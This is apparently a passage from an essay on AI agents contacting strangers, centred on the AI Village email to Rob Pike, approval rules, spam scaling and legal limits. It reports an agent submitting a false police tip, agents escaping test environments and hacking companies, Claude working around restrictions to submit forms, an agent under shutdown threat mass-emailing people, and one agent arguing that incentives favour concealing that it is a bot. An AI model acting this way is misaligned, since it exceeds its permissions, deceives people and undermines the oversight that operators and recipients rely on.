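The staff ask whether the message would provide "substantial value" to the recipient. Binksmith explains that the agents often overestimated the value of their messages or did not consider it at all. A person now has to judge this before an agent sends a message, whereas in December the agents could learn what a recipient thought only after writing. The email to Pike probably would not have passed, since it told him only what he had done himself.

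There are two exceptions. Agents can reply without approval to anyone who writes to them first, and they can contact AI systems outside the Village.

If staff deny a request, the tool prompts the agent not to go ahead. Binksmith mentions no block on the agent's mailbox or browser, so an agent that ignored the answer, or never asked, could apparently still write to a stranger. The system adds a human decision but, like the December ban, relies on the agents to obey.

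The exception for other AI systems can also lead the agents to contact people. On Day 356 (23 March 2026), Tekofsky gave the agents the goal of interacting with AI agents outside the Village. AI Digest reports that within half an hour they had opened more than 20 "outreach issues" on other agents' projects. An issue is a public message on a project's GitHub page, usually read by the project's human maintainers. It is technically neither a pull request nor a comment, the two things Binksmith had banned in December. Sage may also have relaxed that ban for the new goal, or dropped it earlier.

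Sage's question-and-answer page gives no starting date for the approval tool. In February, Tekofsky described only prompting, so Sage probably introduced the tool between then and June. However, she was reviewing 2025 and could have left out a tool introduced in 2026. The March outreach doesn't narrow the range much. Staff could hardly have reviewed more than 20 messages carefully in half an hour, but they would not have had to if Sage already exempted contact with other AI systems.

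The tool was in use in June 2026, and the AI Village newsletter still carried an edition of the same questions and answers in late July, so the rule probably lasted at least into the summer. It is uncertain whether Sage still applies it in December 2026.

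## The dispute over AI agents writing to strangers

In December, Willison wanted a person to decide whether an agent may contact a stranger, and Sage's later approval rule comes close to that, but for a different reason. Binksmith defends the rule by arguing that agents overestimate the value of their messages to recipients, so Sage could drop it if the agents became better judges. Willison wrote that contacting a stranger "needs to remain a uniquely human decision" and made no exception for better models.

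### What a person has to decide

Sage's essay on the autumn emails dealt mostly with false statements, and Willison thought it "completely misses the point". He wrote that agents will obviously make mistakes, and that the fault lay in letting them email real people with no human review. The December email supports his view, since almost everything in it was true and it still caused a much bigger row than the invented endorsements had.

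He also claimed that AI agents can never have "true agency". He gave no argument for this, but his objection may not depend on it. A person who writes to a stranger spends a little time and risks a rebuff, which keeps most people from doing it a hundred times a week, but neither of these held Opus back.

Emails can also be objectionable when a person decided to send them. In *Laying it on thick* (2026), the writer Robin Sloan describes the kind of prompt he thinks is behind a sharp rise in his email. It tells an AI to find 500 people, such as writers, bloggers and YouTubers, who might promote the user's new project, and to send each a customised email from the user's account. Although a person starts the campaign, Sloan finds the emails "plainly rude and dishonest" because they fake an interest in the recipient's work. He doesn't object to cold emails that are "sincerely personal or sincerely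 impersonal". If Willison's rule is meant to prevent campaigns like the one Sloan describes, it has to require a person to review each recipient and message, not just decide to start the campaign.

Willison returned to the subject in May 2026, in *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm*. The company Andon Labs had put an agent called Mona in charge of a café. Mona's order of 120 eggs for a kitchen without a stove mainly affected the café itself. But Mona also sent suppliers emails headed "EMERGENCY" to undo its mistaken orders, and it applied to the police for an outdoor seating permit with a sketch of a street it had never seen. The police sent the sketch back. Willison thought this "a whole lot worse" than the email to Pike and asked operators to stay involved in any outbound action that affects other people.

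That demand is broader than the one he made in December. The suppliers already did business with the café, and the police accept applications from anyone, so neither was in Pike's position. But both had to deal with what Mona sent them, whereas Pike could delete his email.

### What Sage could have learned from drafts

Binksmith defended the experiment by arguing that watching agents pursue open-ended goals is valuable. Hawking was unimpressed and compared the small sum the agents had raised for charity with the cost of creating and running the models. This comparison is harsh, since Sage ran the experiment to observe the agents, and the AI companies would have built the models anyway.

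The objection about consent is more serious. In a Hacker News exchange started by benatkin, the commenter dragonwriter wrote that legitimate research would not directly affect real people without their agreement. Another commenter could not believe anyone would describe a thank-you email that way, and said they had received "more meaningless e-mails" from relatives. Consent would also have been awkward for Sage to get, because an email asking a stranger for permission would itself have been unsolicited.

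But Sage could have learned a good deal from drafts alone. Before Opus clicked Send, Sage could already see whom Opus had chosen and what it had written, so sending the email added only the recipient's reaction. Drafts would not have been enough for the shop and the in-person event that Binksmith mentioned, since an event needs guests. They would have been nearly enough for a week of thank-you notes, if the aim was to see what the agents would do.

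### Harmless thanks, or spam

In suralind's thread, the commenter mgraczyk wrote that the email "causes zero harm to anyone" and was less bad than ordinary spam. Benatkin called it "a nice enough email" and credited it to "nascent AI emotions", a phrase that several people ridiculed. But davorak argued that the email was spam, not a thank-you note, because "no one decided to say thank you to Rob Pike".

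The first half of davorak's argument holds up well. People value thanks because somebody felt grateful and made an effort to express it. Sage's staff had asked for kindness in general and didn't know Pike would receive any. Even nearbuy, who defended Sage against charges of bad intent, agreed that nobody had meant to thank him. It is less clear that the email was spam, which normally suggests advertising or large numbers, even if it failed as a thank-you note. The habryka account thought it "very different" from AI-written marketing, since nobody was using the models for personal gain, and compared the agents to "weird alien children" whose odd society had produced the email as a side effect.

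The agents sent a large number of emails, though. The commenter hijodelsol said that the sender treats the note as not worth their own time but expects the recipient to read it, an imbalance that grows with the number of emails.

### From two hours to a year

A rough calculation supports Binksmith's view that the lost time was minimal. The email to Pike is about 200 words long, including its signature and notice, so suppose a recipient needs one minute to read it and work out what it is. Suppose also that each of the 118 acts the agents had logged by Christmas Eve was an email that one person read. The total would be 118 minutes, just under two hours, spread across 118 people.

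Suppose a thousand other operators give their agents the same goal. The agents send 118,000 emails, which take about 1,970 hours to read, roughly a year of full-time work. If every email went to a different person, each would lose only a minute. But agents looking for someone to thank tend to pick the same famous people, as Haiku and Opus did with Eich and Torvalds. If all thousand groups chose from the same 5,000 well-known people, each person would receive about 24 emails in three days. With ten thousand groups, each would receive 236 emails and spend nearly four hours reading them. Even then, each operator might have sent no one more than one email, and could truthfully say it had wasted very little of anyone's time.

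Nobody would read 236 thank-you notes. Recipients would set up a filter or stop opening email from strangers, and some messages from people with a real reason to write would go unread. Sloan makes this point about promotional email, which he says raises the "noise floor" for sincere senders.

By September 2026, agents on a platform called iLands were doing useless tasks for people and then asking for money, Jason Koebler and Emanuel Maiberg report in *AI Agent Platform Reinvents Spam, Floods Inboxes Worldwide* (2026). Alexander Antipov writes in the Russian article *ИИ-агенты вышли искать работу и первым делом сломали электронную почту* (2026) that there were thousands of these agents.

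Jonas Kgomo's *When the Senders Are Machines* describes an email from an AI agent that signed itself Christopher. The agent criticised how a publishing tool called Caveat was presented and offered to write a short memo on the subject. It disclosed that it was an AI and added that "no is a complete answer". The email was polite, but Kgomo could not tell whether a person had used software to contact him or the software had done so on its own, or who would take responsibility if he replied. The founder of DB Pro, a software business, got two emails from agents after posting on Hacker News. He expects such emails to become normal before etiquette adapts, with people paying for one machine to send pitches and another to reject them.

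### Anti-spam law and GitHub's terms

American anti-spam law probably did not cover the email to Pike. The CAN-SPAM Act applies to emails whose "primary purpose" is to advertise or promote a commercial product or service, according to a guide for businesses from the FTC, the consumer protection agency that enforces the act. A single email that violates it can bring a penalty of up to $53,088.

The guide sorts the content of emails into three groups: commercial, transactional (such as an order confirmation) and "other". An email that mixes commercial and other content counts as commercial if a reasonable recipient would conclude from the subject line or the body that it is mainly an advertisement. Opus's email falls under "other" because its subject line and text were all thanks, and the only thing resembling promotion was the AI Village's web address under the signature. The autumn emails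 are a closer call because they did promote something, though a charity's benefits checker is not a typical commercial product.

An iLands agent selling its services is much more likely to fall under the act. Its emails would then need a clear statement that they are advertisements, a valid postal address and a way to opt out. The FTC also warns that a company can't "contract away" its legal responsibility by hiring another firm to send its marketing. Its guide does not mention AI agents, but blaming the company's own software would seem to be an even weaker excuse.

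GitHub's rules are stricter than the act. Its *Acceptable Use Policies* forbid using information from the site for spamming, "including for the purposes of sending unsolicited emails to users", however the sender obtained it. They also restrict the use of personal information to the purpose the user authorised. By that standard, taking Pike's address from a commit to email him looks like a clear breach. Sage could have argued that one friendly note may not amount to "spamming", although Opus sent many. It could also have argued that the ban protects GitHub's users, whereas a commit can contain the address of someone who has no GitHub account.

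In benatkin's thread, dragonwriter had called the method "scummy behavior" even for a human, without citing GitHub's terms. The commenter was wrong to call the visible address a "glitch", but the terms support the rest of the complaint.

### Agents that wrote to experts

Not every recipient was angry. In late February 2026 Henry Shevlin, a philosopher at the University of Cambridge who works on AI ethics, received an email headed "A note from an unusual reader". According to Fast Company's *What happens when an AI agent decides to email you*, the sender asked about his recent paper on whether AI models could detect their own lack of consciousness. In the second paragraph the sender identified itself as a Claude Sonnet model running as an autonomous agent. Shevlin found the email sophisticated and wrote back.

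Alexander Yue, a Stanford student, had built the agent in 306 lines of code. He gave it memory, web access and a limited amount of credit, and told it to decide for itself what to do. It began reading philosophy papers and emailed three researchers, including Shevlin. The other two, at Anthropic and Google DeepMind, did not reply. Neither Yue nor Shevlin took the email as evidence that the agent was conscious.

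This agent did better than Opus because it wrote to very few people and had something specific to ask. Shevlin took the time to answer, but the agent never read his reply, perhaps because of an error. Other agents then saw his post about the exchange and emailed him as well. He expects everyone to get such emails soon and thinks he may need an agent of his own to filter them.

The security expert Bruce Schneier published two emails in September in *AI Agents Are Now Emailing Me with Their Security Concerns*. One came from an agent calling itself Tenner, which had a server, $4.75 in cryptocurrency and 24 hours to turn the money into $10. Its rules forbade it to claim to be human if anyone sincerely asked. Tenner reported that websites had turned it away just as they would a bot that didn't disclose what it was, and that "every incentive in that design points toward concealment".

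Tenner's evidence doesn't quite support this. If websites treat both kinds of bot the same, an honest one neither gains nor loses by declaring itself. The other email, from a different agent, supports the argument better. That agent had surveyed 257 sign-up forms on Lemmy, a network of discussion sites, and found that eight contained instructions meant to catch bots. One site also stated on its form that it would refuse AI-generated applications. On a site like that, a bot that hides well has an advantage over one that declares itself.

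Email was more open to Tenner than the web was. It set up its own mail server, and the receiving systems accepted six of its seven messages. This supports Willison's point that taking away an agent's account may not stop it from sending email, and suggests that a declared bot can reach people fairly easily. Those people may still not want to hear from it, and Opus's disclosure did not calm Pike.

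One of Schneier's readers suspected that a person was posing as an autonomous agent. Schneier replied "Possibly", though he thought both emails read like AI. If a person did tell Tenner to write to Schneier, that email has more in common with the promotions Sloan complained about than with the email to Pike.

### When an agent should contact an outsider

Damien Charlotin, a scholar of AI and law, argues in *A Lawyer for AI Agents* (2026) that agents sometimes contact outsiders too little. He cites agents that had recently broken out of their test environments and hacked companies, and one that hacked a gym's booking system to get its user into a class. None of them told anyone. He suggests that they may have had no obvious way to, and that people in trouble are more willing to talk if they can do so safely, which is one reason lawyers exist. He therefore set up a site where agents can contact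 him for legal advice. He admits that the project is "partly a bit" and partly a trap for rogue agents.

His broader argument raises a problem for any rule requiring operators to approve every first contact. Lawyers, auditors and those who protect whistleblowers are useful because they don't answer to the operator. An operator who reads every message before it is sent could block one reporting the operator's own wrongdoing.

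Still, Charlotin has invited the emails. His argument supports letting agents email a few people who have agreed to hear from them, but not sending an unsolicited thank-you to a famous programmer.

Messages from AI agents can cause problems even where the public is invited to write, as happened on a Philadelphia police website that collects tips about unsolved murders. On 18 July 2026, Claude Haiku 4.5, the model behind most of the thank-you emails, filled in the site's form and indicated that it might have information about a case, though it had none. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that its task was to make up and carry out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. The police learned of the tip only in October, when Anthropic told them. They found it in the site's records, labelled as spam and never forwarded to investigators.

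An agent that reports crimes to a tip line or seeks legal advice is useful only if what it reports is true, though Willison was right that accuracy made little difference to the thank-you notes.

### Who answers for the message

Anthropic was running the Philadelphia test, so the police knew whom to hold responsible. In December it had only made the model, but some people blamed it anyway because of the sender's name. In suralind's thread, aoeusnth1 defended the name because the email did come from Claude, and said Anthropic wants Claude to have its own identity. xp84 thought Anthropic should forbid customers from using the name this way, because the blame for what Claude does under instruction belongs to whoever operates it.

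Xp84 has the stronger argument. A model's name usefully identifies what wrote the email, but it doesn't give the recipient anyone to complain to. The FTC requires the sender's details in commercial email to identify "the person or business who initiated the message". A sender line such as "Sage, using Claude Opus 4.5" would have given Pike both pieces of information. Shevlin had to wait most of a month for Yue to come forward.

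An operator's responsibility also depends on the instructions they gave. Someone who tells an agent to send 500 promotional emails is responsible for them just as if they had typed each one.

When the goal is broad, the agent picks the recipients, but the operator still chooses the goal and supplies the means of contacting them. Haiku's false tip is an example, since its task was very open and nobody had asked it to contact the police. Nearbuy argued that Sage did not specifically know its agents would send emails, which is hard to accept after what had happened that autumn. The commenter account42 replied that anyone who runs a program capable of sending email is responsible for what it sends. The operator can also put pressure on the agent. A reader of Schneier's post describes an experiment by the mathematician Hannah Fry in which an agent selling novelty mugs faced shutdown if it made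 no sale, and sent unsolicited emails to about 200 recipients.

Agents sometimes also contact strangers against instructions, though the email to Pike did not break a rule of this kind, because Sage had not yet banned such emails. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) lists sensitive forms that Claude submitted when it should not have. Fortune mentions one case in which Claude sent forms to a government website instead of stopping before submission. Anthropic describes most of the incidents as "persistence", meaning that Claude worked around a restriction when it could not finish a task as given. It reports minimal real-world impact and is changing its training. An operator who forbids contact is less to blame than one who never considered it, but now that such cases are public, operators can't assume that an agent will always follow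 the instruction.

### A draft rule for open-source projects

The Apache Software Foundation's *AI Agents and AGENTS.md Files* nevertheless relies on instructions. The foundation supports many open-source software projects, and an AGENTS.md file contains instructions for coding agents working on a particular one. The page is a draft and not yet the foundation's guidance. Its suggested text tells agents "Do not publish". Under that text, agents should write anything that needs sending, including mailing list replies, and leave a person to send it.

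The foundation's reasons are partly legal. It explains that since 2 August 2026, the EU's AI Act has required publishers to label AI-generated text meant to inform the public, unless a human has reviewed it and a named person takes editorial responsibility. A private thank-you note would hardly fall under that requirement, but the proposed rule is deliberately wider than the law and covers every public channel. According to the draft, approval also means little if people don't read what they approve. The same applies to Sage's staff and their approval tool.

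The draft says that telling a human to review doesn't stop an agent from posting, but that telling the agent not to post does. The second claim is too confident, and Anthropic's report gives reason to doubt it. The draft also tells agents not to merge their own changes "even where you have permission to", so the foundation expects some of them to have that permission. A project that wanted to be sure agents couldn't merge their own changes could remove the permission.
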